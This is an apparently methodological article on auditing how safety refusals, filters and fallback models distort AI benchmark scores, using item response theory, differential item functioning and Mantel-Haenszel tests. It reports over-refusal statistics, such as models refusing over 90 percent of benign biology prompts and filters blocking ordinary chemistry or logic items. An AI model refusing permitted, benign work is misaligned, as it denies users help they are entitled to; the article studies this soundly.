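A model's reputation doesn't reliably show which group it belongs in. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, refused 94.6 percent of the prompts in RefusalBench, more than any other model, and even 91.5 percent of the benign ones. Yet it refused fewer than 30 percent of the hazardous prompts in BioTIER. The prompts differed, and the researchers may also have accessed the model differently. It's safer to group models by measuring their refusals through the same interface the audit will use, on separate prompts about similar subjects. Grouping them by their refusals on the audited items would make the result circular.

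The auditor should also choose the groups of models before looking at the results, because someone who tries enough groupings will find an excess gap by chance. Stewart and colleagues specified two groupings in advance. The first compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, the only named developers with enough models for a stable comparison of single items. The second compared 48 closed models with 33 whose weights were open or similarly available.

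### Humans as the reference group

Human test-takers have no safety training or filters, and thousands of their answers already exist for many exams. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) used humans as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. The goal was to find exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for AI, so that teachers could design better assessments. The study did not examine safeguards.

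One study compared humans and chatbots on a 22-item high-school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times, giving 120 artificial students. For each item, the study matched humans and chatbots on their scores on the other items, then used logistic regression to check whether being a chatbot still changed the chance of answering it correctly. To gauge false alarms, the study repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen humans in place of the chatbots.

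The regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance-exam items. In the runs without chatbots, it never flagged an entrance-exam item, but it flagged three chemistry items at least eight times each. All three correlated weakly with the rest of the test, and the researchers recommend leaving such items out. One of the three was also among the ten chemistry items flagged originally.

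They also tried an older method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, which flagged more items and raised more false alarms. On every item that both methods flagged, its published results give the opposite direction from the regression's. On chemistry item 16, for example, 92 percent of the chatbot answers were correct and 43 percent of the students', yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list it as a chatbot disadvantage. The regression's directions agree with the raw pass rates, so the Mantel-Haenszel signs are probably reversed. Checking signs against raw pass rates is useful in any audit, because a reversed sign would make suppressed items look favored.

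It is discouraging for an audit of safeguards that nearly half the items, all ordinary school chemistry, were flagged as functioning differently for humans and chatbots. The subject experts who reviewed the flagged items attributed the chatbots' weak results to diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations, and their strong results to problems governed by clear rules. Zeinfeld and colleagues add that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training, and that the tests may measure several abilities at once. An audit that used humans as the reference group would have to separate any effect of safeguards from all these other influences. The 120 artificial students also provide much less information than 120 human students would, because 20 runs of one chatbot resemble each other far more than 20 students do.

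Humans are more useful for checking whether the sensitive items are inherently harder than the neutral ones. If virologists find them no harder, difficulty is a less likely explanation for the models' gap. Models are better for the main comparison, preferably in two or more reference groups with different weaknesses. For example, a base model and another developer's model are unlikely to share the same peculiarities, so an excess gap of similar size against both probably wouldn't be caused by the peculiarities of either one.

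### Labelling the items

Raters should decide which items are sensitive without seeing any model's answers. If they know which items the models failed, they will tend to find something sensitive in those items, and the analysis will then confirm their guess. At least two raters should rate each item so that the auditor can report how often they agree. In the chemistry study, the experts saw which items were flagged and the direction of each effect, but did not examine the unflagged items. That's a reasonable way to look for explanations, but it can't show that items with diagrams are flagged more often than items without. Weidener and colleagues fixed their prompts and risk labels before testing any model, so the results could not influence the labels.

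A yes-or-no label also loses information about the degree of risk. BioTIER contains 542 prompts, written by 15 experts, that each had to pass three rounds of review. It sorts them into three tiers. The top tier has 249 prompts on subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, and BioTIER recommends that models refuse these for all ordinary users. The middle tier has 149 prompts on research with notable potential for misuse, which BioTIER would have models answer for verified scientists. The remaining 144 cover biology that anyone should be able to ask about.

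Even the lowest tier is not uniform. Ten of its 24 themes, such as pathogen evolution and the history of biological weapons, are deliberately close to the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 of the tier's prompts in at least seven of ten attempts. These were 23 of the 60 prompts on those ten themes (38 percent) and 10 of the other 84 (12 percent). An auditor who labelled the whole tier neutral would mix items with very different chances of refusal and choose some poor anchors.

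With graded labels, the auditor can check whether the excess gap grows as the rated sensitivity rises. Safeguards should usually produce such a trend, while a general weakness in biology would not. The trend isn't proof of safeguards, since the most sensitive subjects may also be the most obscure. Safeguards may also produce no trend if a strict filter blocks every grade alike. Kimi K2.6, the model that refused most, refused 91.5, 97.0 and 95.3 percent of the benign, borderline and dual-use prompts. If neutral items came from that benign tier, the interaction would almost vanish for this model. Some neutral items should therefore come from outside the restricted field, and the auditor should confirm that the focal models answer them.

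BioTIER and RefusalBench record whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right, so their prompts can't be used directly to test capability. An auditor can apply their grading schemes to a benchmark that has correct answers.

### Matching items and writing pairs

Sensitive and neutral items should differ only in sensitivity, and should especially match in subject, format and difficulty. BioTIER acknowledges that its tiers differ in other ways too. Prompts in the lowest tier are generally shorter and more conceptual, while those in the hazardous tiers more often ask for something practical. Practicality itself affects refusals, so a comparison between the tiers partly measures how models react to practical requests. The effect also varies by developer, with Anthropic's models refusing conceptual questions more often than other developers' models did.

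Refusals make items look harder than they are, so an auditor matching items on difficulty should estimate it from the reference group alone or from human experts. Items that no model passes aren't useful either. In David and Gervais's study, every version of Gemma 4 failed all the tasks that required triggering a flaw or verifying a patch, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any difference between the versions.

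Weidener and colleagues wrote RefusalBench, a set of 47 matched triples. Each triple poses the same kind of protein-design task about three different targets. In one, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human receptor, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a staphylococcal toxin. Official lists, such as the US register of dangerous pathogens and toxins, determine each target's risk tier. This makes the labels easy to reproduce, but a filter may not follow those lists.

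The researchers checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between tiers and that no technical keyword appeared in only one of them. The match is still imperfect, because in the triple they print, the benign and dual-use versions also differ in the software named and the binding strength requested.

Their results show why neutral and sensitive items need to share the same task. Anthropic's models refused 10.1 percent of benign prompts on predicting a structure and 83.6 percent of benign prompts on designing an enzyme, although all of these prompts were about human proteins. If the neutral items were mostly structure prediction and the sensitive ones mostly enzyme design, the auditor would find a large gap that had nothing to do with pathogens.

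The closest match is a pair of questions that differ only in sensitive wording. One version might ask which line of a program an attacker could exploit, and the other which line lets the program read past the end of its memory. The code and the correct answer are the same, so a model that answers only the plainer version correctly evidently has the knowledge. These pairs largely remove the need to assume equal gaps, because both versions draw on the same knowledge.

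A prompt's wording can greatly affect how often models refuse it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defense competition. Models refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of prompts with equivalent meaning but without those words.

Both versions also need the same response format. *SameFact* (2026) tested six models on 300 pairs of scenarios that differ in one safety-relevant fact, using three formats. The model either judged the situation explicitly, decided whether to allow a proposed action, or chose its own first action. Changing the fact had a larger effect in some formats than in others, so an effect measured with multiple-choice questions may not carry over to agent tasks.

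Reworded pairs, however, detect only a reaction to wording, and some subjects are sensitive no matter how they are worded. If a question is about making a pathogen more transmissible, a filter that recognizes the subject will block both versions. The pair would then show no difference, even though the model lost both points because of the safeguard. An audit therefore needs matched neutral items on other subjects as well as reworded pairs.

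### The test date as part of the model's identity

A model's filters can change while its name stays the same, so the model can also move from one group to the other. BioTIER's developers tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same prompts and grading. The table shows the share of hazardous prompts that each model refused.

| | May | July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
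| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In about seven weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing less than GPT-5.5 to refusing far more. All its refusals in May were ordinary text, but by July nearly all were blocks by the interface, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. An auditor who grouped Gemini with the lightly safeguarded models in May would have needed to reclassify it by July.

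The four models' answers to harmless prompts changed by about two points at most over the same period, but later results show that neutral items can shift too. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless and borderline prompts on October 29 and 56.7 percent on November 5, while its refusals of hazardous prompts hardly changed. SecureBio, which develops BioTIER, traced the increase to the interface blocking less often. If an auditor had run the sensitive items in October and the neutral ones in November, the change in blocking alone could have produced an interaction.

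Each row of the response matrix should therefore represent a model accessed through a particular interface on a particular date. The simplest precaution is to run all the models within a few days, with sensitive and neutral items in mixed order, and to repeat a small sample at the end to check for changes. The sample needs several attempts per item, because a model may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. BioTIER used ten attempts per prompt, and Weidener and colleagues used five.

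## Scoring refusals, blocks and substituted answers

After choosing the items and models, the auditor has to decide what to enter in the response matrix when a model refuses, a filter blocks it or another model answers instead. The choice can change a score several times over. In September 2026, Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1 on the 262 tasks of SRE Bench, with two older Claude models as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the older models contributed to 195 of the tasks. The score was 22.90 percent (60 passes) with their help and 10.69 percent (28 passes) with those tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or about 42 percent.

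| Scoring rule | Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | What a user gets without a fallback |
| Accept the fallback's answers | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | What a user gets with the fallback |
| Drop refused tasks | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | Accuracy on the tasks the filters let through |
| Record refusals separately | 67 of 262 done alone; 28 of those 67 passed | Willingness and accuracy, as two quantities |

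For an auditor who wants to know what Fable 5.1 can do, the 10.7 percent score mixes the model's ability with the effect of filtering, and the 22.9 percent score includes results from two other models. The 41.8 percent score comes from Fable 5.1 alone, but the filters determined which tasks counted. Recording refusals separately doesn't produce a single score, but it preserves the information needed to estimate ability. If the log also includes the fallback's results, anyone can calculate the other scores from it.

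### How two testing companies scored Claude Fable 5

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Fable 5 before its release in June and accepted the fallback's answers. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, and took first place. About 8 percent of tasks fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, most of them scientific questions. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office work, only 2 percent of tasks fell back.

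On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Fable 5 scored 53 percent, with Opus 4.8 answering 9 percent of the questions in its place. Counting those questions as failures would have given a score between 44 and 53 percent, depending on how many Opus 4.8 got right. Opus 4.8 scored just under 46 percent on the whole exam. If it did about as well on the diverted questions, Fable 5's own score would be about 49 percent, still first but with less than half the lead.

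In September, Artificial Analysis again published blended scores for Fable 5.1, but gave the fallback's share as about 4 percent of output tokens (the units of text a model produces). Answers to science questions are short compared with the output from long agentic tasks, so 4 percent of the tokens could be a much larger share of the questions. The figure therefore doesn't show that fallbacks had halved since June.

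Vals AI published both kinds of score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But it lowered the model's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved it from second place to 94th.

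The two scores on GPQA differ by 37.6 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have supplied correct answers to 37.6 percent of the questions. The filters therefore stopped at least that share of the questions, and at most the 44.4 percent that Fable 5 did not answer correctly itself. This means Fable 5 was right on at least 89 percent of the questions it answered.

The scoring rule can also affect close rankings. It changed Fable 5.1's Vals Index score by 1.02 points, though Vals AI found a change of only 0.35 points for Claude Opus 5. The top three models in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) were within 0.83 points of each other in the November 25, 2026 ranking.

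Auditors who run their own tests need to check what their software does with refusals. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, documents this for the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect. By default, a refused task typically scores zero, like any other failure, but auditors can set Inspect to report an error instead. When a fallback model answers in place of the one that refused, Inspect records which model answered, but Anthropic's API does not report which policy area triggered the filter. An auditor who wants both the reason for the refusal and the fallback's answer therefore has to run the item twice, once with the fallback and once without.

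### Bounds on the missing answers

The model would have answered each refused question either right or wrong, so its accuracy without refusals must lie between two bounds. In the biomedical study described earlier, Fable 5 got 1,015 of the 1,273 MedQA questions right and 36 wrong, and refused 222. Its accuracy would be 79.7 percent (1,015/1,273) if it had answered all the refused questions wrong, and 97.2 percent (1,237/1,273) if it had answered them all right. The difference between the bounds always equals the refusal rate.

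| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 65.0% | 85.0% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 57.7% | about 70% | 54.6% |
| RareBench (first diagnosis) | 0.4% | 99.7% | 27.7% |

On MedXpertQA, Fable 5 leads even if every refused question is counted as wrong, so the refusals don't affect its rank, though sampling error still could. On MedQA and PubMedQA, the best competitor's score falls between Fable 5's lower and upper bounds, so the order depends on how Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused. On RareBench, the bounds are too far apart to be useful.

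Weak assumptions can narrow a range. If Fable 5 would do at least as well as random guessing among four options, it would get at least about 55 of the refused MedQA questions right, which raises the lower end of the range to 84 percent.

Fable 5 scored 96.6 percent on the MedQA questions it answered. Treating that as its accuracy on all of MedQA requires the much stronger assumption that it would do as well on the questions it refused. The figure also isn't comparable with GPT-5's 96.0 percent, which covers the whole benchmark.

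A fairer comparison would score every model on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered. Okonkwo and colleagues don't report that score for GPT-5, but we can work out a range from their other numbers. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. All three comparison models, including GPT-5, got 215 of those 258 right, so GPT-5 correctly answered between 179 and 222 of the questions Fable 5 refused. Subtracting these from GPT-5's 1,222 correct answers overall leaves between 1,000 and 1,043 on the common questions, or 95.1 to 99.2 percent. Fable 5's 96.6 percent lies within this range, so it isn't clear which model did better.

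The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, did make such a comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on the tasks Fable 5 completed without a fallback, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent. GPT-5.5 passed nearly the same share of the full set, 24.0 percent, so the filters apparently hadn't left Fable 5 with unusually easy tasks.

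Restricting the comparison to common items makes it fairer, but excludes the sensitive questions that the audit is about. It can also leave few cases to compare. On RareBench, only six would remain under the original prompt.

### A model with separate willingness and ability

Test researchers face a similar problem when students skip questions. One approach is to break each response into a series of yes-or-no steps. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) describes models of this kind, called IR-trees, in which every step has its own parameters for the person and the item. For refusals, two steps are enough:

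P(right) = P(answers) × P(right if it answers)

The second factor is the two-parameter logistic model introduced earlier. The first can have a similar form:

P(answers) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ − s)))

Here τ is the model's tendency to answer, and s is how strongly the item provokes refusals. If τ is 0.41 higher than s, the model answers 60 percent of the time.

*An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) also gives each test-taker a separate parameter for missing answers and allows it to correlate with ability. The correlation might well be negative among AI models if developers apply the most safeguards to their most capable models.

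To fit the two-step model, the analyst codes each item as answered or refused, then codes the answered ones as right or wrong. A refusal lowers the estimate of willingness and is treated as missing data when estimating ability. This is better than answered-only accuracy because it accounts for how hard the answered items were, using difficulties estimated from models that answered more items. An estimate of Fable 5's medical ability would then adjust for the difficulty of the questions it answered, but would still assume that basic science and clinical medicine draw on the same ability.

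Whether a model answers also depends on the software around it. The biology software company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time on SpatialBench-Verified when it ran in an agent program called Pi, but 16.8 percent of the time in Claude Code. Retries can also change the refusal rate. One kind of agent in Inspect retries a refused step up to three times by default, and another doesn't retry. A model with a 60 percent chance of answering on each attempt would answer 97 percent of the time with up to three retries, if the attempts were independent.

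### Why counting refusals as wrong creates DIF

Suppose a focal model answers an item with probability w, whatever its ability, and let x be its ability minus the item's difficulty. With a discrimination of 1, its odds of being right when it answers are eˣ, so its chance of being right is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). If refusals count as wrong, that chance becomes weˣ/(1 + eˣ), and the odds become

weˣ / (1 + (1 − w)eˣ)

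Taking the logarithm and subtracting it from x shows how much harder the item appears to be, in logits:

Extra difficulty = ln[(1 + (1 − w)eˣ) / w]

If the model always answers, w is 1 and the extra difficulty is zero. For any lower w, the extra difficulty grows with x. The table shows this for a model that answers 60 percent of the time.

| Ability minus difficulty | Right if it always answered | Right with refusals counted as wrong | Extra difficulty (logits) |
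|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 16.1% | 0.65 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 57.2% | 2.71 |

A model 1 logit above the item's difficulty appears to face an item 1.25 logits harder, and a model 3 logits above it appears to face one 2.71 logits harder. The extra difficulty approaches 0.51 logits for very weak models and grows without limit as ability increases. The scoring rule alone creates this non-uniform DIF, since the item is equally hard for every model that answers it, and no single correction to the item's difficulty can remove it.

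If the analyst instead leaves refused cells blank, this DIF disappears, but only if refusing is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer. In that case, the focal models follow the same curve as the reference models on the items they answer.

### When willingness depends on knowledge

Accuracy on answered items alone can overstate or understate a model's capability. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 equally difficult virology items right if it answered them all. If it answers 72 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20, perhaps because it tends to decline when unsure, its answered-only accuracy is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent. Suppose instead that it answers every item, but an output filter blocks accurate hazardous detail and lets vague or mistaken answers through. If 32 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones get through, accuracy on those answers is 32 out of 50, or 64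 percent.

The two-step formula still gives the correct overall pass rates of 72 and 32 percent. But its second factor, accuracy on the answered items, no longer shows what the model would score on all items. Leaving the refusals blank would overestimate the model's ability in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

Human test-takers often skip questions because they don't know the answer. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* (Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda, 2018) assumes that a person who doesn't know the answer either guesses or skips, depending on their general tendency to skip. Under this assumption, a skipped question is evidence of ignorance, and treating it as missing data discards that evidence.

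The right way to score a missing answer can vary within one test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analyzed a test of mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. For a set of items, mostly in mathematics, the chance of responding depended significantly on ability, so penalizing a missing answer was reasonable. For the logic and verbal items, it depended only weakly on ability. Ignoring the missing answers changed some of the study's main conclusions, including which ability group people belonged to.

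AI models also decline some questions because they don't know the answer. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall and how often models guess, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 percent of the questions and Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8 percent. An auditor needs to label "I don't know" separately from "I can't help with that", because only the first is direct evidence about ability.

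The timing of a refusal can suggest whether it depended on the model's answer. LatchBio found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals on biosecurity benchmarks came almost instantly, which suggests a filter that reads only the question. Such a filter can't react to whether the model knows the answer, although it may still block subjects in which the model happens to be weak. On LatchBio's other benchmarks, most refusals came later, so the content of the answer could have played a part. If a model refuses the same items on some attempts but answers them on others, the auditor can also check whether the items it refuses more often are the ones it gets wrong more often when it answers.

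### Mistakes in detecting refusals

All of these methods need an accurate record of which responses were refusals. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) show in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* how unreliable that record can be. They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys conducted in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the models' answers with those of people in 16 countries. They focused on 29 questions about subjects that safety training often targets, such as LGBTQ+ acceptance and domestic violence.

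When a model refused, the researchers took the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers just before it began its response. They averaged these into a predicted answer and scored its closeness to the national survey average, where 1 is a perfect match. On the sensitive questions, the predictions behind refusals scored 0.718, while the answers that models gave scored 0.690. The researchers call this the "alignment veto", meaning that safety training stops the model from giving a reasonably accurate answer it has already formed.

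The difference is small, and selection could explain part of it because the refused and answered questions were different. An averaged prediction may also be closer to a survey average than a single chosen answer is, but that would help refusals on every kind of question, and the researchers found no gap on the 788 moderately sensitive ones. They also found that suppressing the internal signal for refusal made a model give the answer it had been withholding. However, the average gap disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, so the effect may be limited to a narrow range of subjects.

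The study detected refusals by searching for common phrases and then using a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, to classify the full response. Three people checked 500 of the responses labelled as refusals and found that 136 (27.2 percent) contained a substantive answer. Some included a disclaimer about having no survey data, followed by an estimate. Others contained no personal opinion but gave the requested value as a hypothetical. An automatic screen, validated against the human labels, flagged 36.5 percent of all 218,901 supposed refusals as probably mislabelled.

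The main finding held after the correction. Excluding the flagged responses raised the accuracy gap from 0.025 to 0.030, as one would expect if the mislabelled responses had been diluting it. Across all 26 models, the refusal rate was on average 7.3 percentage points higher on sensitive questions than on benign ones before the correction, and still 6.2 points higher after it.

The correction mattered far more for some individual models. The excess fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points for FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic-specialized model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 points for Aya-Expanse-8B. Both tend to give long, hedged responses that the judge misclassified as refusals. Errors like these could lead auditors to put a model in the wrong group or mistake a wordy style for a safeguard.

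A scoring program should therefore look for an answer before it looks for a refusal, and score a hedged answer like any other. The API's stop reason identifies blocks more reliably than phrases do. Empty responses, such as all of Fable 5's refusals on RareBench under the original prompt, contain no answer for the program to miss. For refusals written as ordinary text, a person should check a sample from each model, because an error rate averaged over all the models would not have revealed the problem with FANAR.

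## Testing questions for bias, one by one and as a set

Once the response matrix records refusals properly, an auditor can test whether focal models do worse on each sensitive item than reference models of the same ability. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability from its answers to the neutral anchor items alone.
2. Match focal and reference models on that estimate.
3. Compare the two groups' chances of passing each sensitive item.
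4. Run the same comparison on each anchor, drop any that favor one group, and start again until the list of anchors stops changing.
5. Correct the results for the number of tests.

It makes sense to run the tests twice, once with refusals counted as wrong and once with them left blank. The first run shows the whole effect of safeguards on the score, and the second shows whether the focal models also do worse on the items they answer, for example because their answers are less detailed. If an item shows DIF only when refusals count as wrong, the refusals probably caused it.

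### Why sensitive items must stay out of the matching score

Total benchmark scores are the easiest basis for matching models, but they already contain the penalty that the auditor is looking for. Suppose 30 percent of the items are sensitive and each is 1 logit harder for focal models, while the other 70 percent work the same way for all models. The data alone don't fix the zero point of the ability scale, so the analyst has to set it by assumption. Analysts commonly center the scale on all the items. This means assuming that the average item is equally hard for both groups.

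Here that assumption is false, because the average item is 0.3 logits harder for focal models (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0). The analysis attributes this difference to ability and rates every focal model 0.3 logits too low. Compared with other models at the same rated ability, focal models then appear to have a penalty of only 0.7 logits on the sensitive items and an advantage of 0.3 logits on the neutral items, which have no bias. If the analyst centers the scale on the neutral items instead, the analysis gives the correct penalties of 1 logit on the sensitive items and zero on the neutral ones.

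mirt's *(Generalized) Simultaneous Item Bias Test (SIBTEST)*, a manual page for a statistics package, includes a simulation of this problem. It has 30 items and 1,500 simulated test-takers, and half the items function differently in the focal group, mostly in its favor. With five unaffected items as anchors, none of the other ten unaffected items showed significant DIF. With all the other items as anchors, seven of the first eleven unaffected items did, and all seven appeared to disadvantage the focal group.

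### Choosing and cleaning the anchors

Analysts often start with a matching score based on all the questions, then remove the suspicious ones from it, a process called purification. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes a two-step version used at the Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS runs a preliminary DIF analysis, removes the flagged questions from the score, and matches people again on the remaining questions. *Differential Item Functioning* (Briggs) describes the program lordif, which repeats the analysis until two rounds in a row flag the same questions. In each round, lordif gives flagged questions separate parameters for each group and uses the unflagged ones to keep the groups on a common scale.

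Purification works only if the biased items are a minority. The table extends the 1-logit penalty example to different shares of sensitive items. It assumes precise estimates and an analyst who starts with all items as anchors and drops those that appear biased by more than 0.43 logits.

| Share of items with the penalty | Apparent penalty on sensitive items | Apparent advantage on neutral items | Result of purification |
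|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Correct: penalty of 1.0 on sensitive items |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | Correct: penalty of 1.0 on sensitive items |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | No anchors left |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 | Reversed: advantage of 1.0 on neutral items |

In the last row, the analyst removes the neutral items and keeps the sensitive ones, so the safeguards seem to make focal models better at neutral questions. This could easily happen with a benchmark of virology or software exploits, where most or all of the items are sensitive. As Briggs points out, if every item is biased against the focal group, an auditor can't use scores from the same test to distinguish the bias from a real difference in ability. The auditor then has to bring in neutral items from elsewhere.

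Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, simulated purification under 40 conditions. Purification generally improved the results when all the DIF ran in one direction and made them slightly worse when DIF in opposite directions balanced out. They recommend purification when the pattern is unknown, because skipping it can do much more harm than using it. Safeguards should mostly lower scores, so the DIF they cause should run mostly in one direction, where purification generally helps.

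Studies of AI benchmarks have mostly selected anchors from the data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between five model families, such as Qwen and Llama. They purified in three rounds and kept the half of items with the least DIF, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty.

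Their results show that the choice of items can change which of two close models ranks higher. On MMLU-Pro, 47.1 percent of close pairs (models from different families within one percentage point of each other) swapped places when scored only on the low-DIF items, compared with a median of 18.5 percent for random subsets of the same length and mix. Three of the other four benchmarks showed a similar excess over random subsets, and the fourth showed none. Overall rankings stayed much the same on all five.

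In an audit of safeguards, unlike in these studies, the auditor already has a reason to suspect particular items, and so can choose neutral items as anchors based on their content and purify only within that set. This would catch a supposedly neutral item that a filter blocks, like the logic puzzles in formal notation that filters stopped for Claude Opus 5. A sensitive item should not become an anchor just because it passes the test, since a test with few models misses many real effects. Purifying also leaves fewer anchors, which makes the measurement of ability less precise.

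### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their test in 1959 for studies of disease, and it later became a standard way to look for differential item functioning (DIF). The analyst sorts the models into ability bands and compares the groups' odds of passing an item within each band. The test then combines the results from all the bands into a single odds ratio.

Suppose we give a virology item to 60 reference and 60 focal models, with 20 from each group in each of three bands. Each value in the last two columns of the table is a count from one group times a count from the other, divided by the 40 models in the band.

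| Ability band | Reference right / wrong | Focal right / wrong | Reference right × focal wrong ÷ 40 | Reference wrong × focal right ÷ 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 / 10 | 6 / 14 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Middle | 15 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| High | 18 / 2 | 15 / 5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Total | 43 / 17 | 31 / 29 | 9.50 | 3.50 |

The common odds ratio is 9.50/3.50, or 2.71. At the same level of ability, a reference model's odds of passing the item are 2.71 times a focal model's. The natural logarithm of 2.71 is 1.00, so the item is about 1 logit harder for the focal group.

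To check whether chance could explain this, the analyst calculates how many right answers the reference group would have if group membership made no difference. Each group supplies half the models in every band, so the reference models should have half of the right answers: 8, 12.5 and 16.5, or 37 in total. They actually have 43, which is 6 more. The test statistic is

χ² = (|43 − 37| − 0.5)² / 6.35 = 4.77

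The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which accounts for counts being whole numbers. The 6.35 is the variance of the reference group's count, summed over the bands. In each band, the variance equals the product of the two group sizes, the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers, divided by N²(N − 1), where N is 40. Chance alone would produce a statistic of 4.77 or more about 3 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.03).

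The bands have to be narrow enough that the models in each are comparable. Briggs used ten bands for 1,500 students, but Stewart and colleagues had only 81 models and used three. If the focal models are the stronger ones within a wide band, their extra ability will hide part of the penalty.

### Small, moderate and large effects

A significant result may still be too small to matter. ETS therefore also classifies the size of the effect, which it calculates by multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. A negative result means the item is harder for the focal group. For the virology item the effect is −2.35, with a standard error of 0.99. Zieky gives the rules for the three categories:

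| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A (little or no DIF) | Not significantly different from zero, or smaller than 1.0 in size |
| B (small to moderate) | Everything else |
| C (large) | At least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.0 |

An effect of 1.0 corresponds to 0.43 logits, the limit used in the purification example, and 1.5 corresponds to 0.64 logits. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these limits into pass rates. If reference models pass an item half the time, focal models of equal ability pass it about 39 percent of the time at the lower limit and 35 percent at the upper one.

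The virology item belongs in category B. Its effect is significantly different from zero and larger than 1.0, which rules out category A. The effect is also well above 1.5, but category C requires it to be significantly greater than 1.0. It exceeds 1.0 by only 1.35, or 1.36 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires 1.645. With this standard error, the effect would have to reach about 2.63 for the item to be in category C. An item with a true penalty of 1 logit would reach that threshold in only about four out of ten audits.

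Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. Both Briggs and Cichrová et al. present a simpler version based only on effect size, which would put the virology item in category C. Auditors should therefore state which version they used and report the effect size with its standard error.

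Classifications can also depend on how the analyst measures the effect. Cichrová and colleagues analyzed a health survey of 180,553 adolescents, in which 15-year-olds were more likely to report trouble sleeping than 11-year-olds with the same total score. By the usual cutoffs, the difference was large when measured by the odds ratio, moderate when measured by the average gap in percentage points, and negligible when measured by R², the share of variation explained.

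Simulations covered over a thousand combinations of sample size, test length, amount of DIF and other conditions. For uniform DIF, the usual cutoffs for R² put only 27 percent of the biased items in the right category, and revised cutoffs raised this to 63 percent. The Mantel-Haenszel measure got 59 percent right with its usual cutoffs. Even a good measure therefore misclassifies about four items in ten, so a category alone is weak evidence about a single item.

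### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel test assumes that the odds ratio is about the same in every band. It can miss an item that favors one group at low ability and the other at high ability. Logistic regression lets the gap change with ability, and it uses each model's ability estimate directly instead of sorting models into bands. For each item, the analyst fits

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

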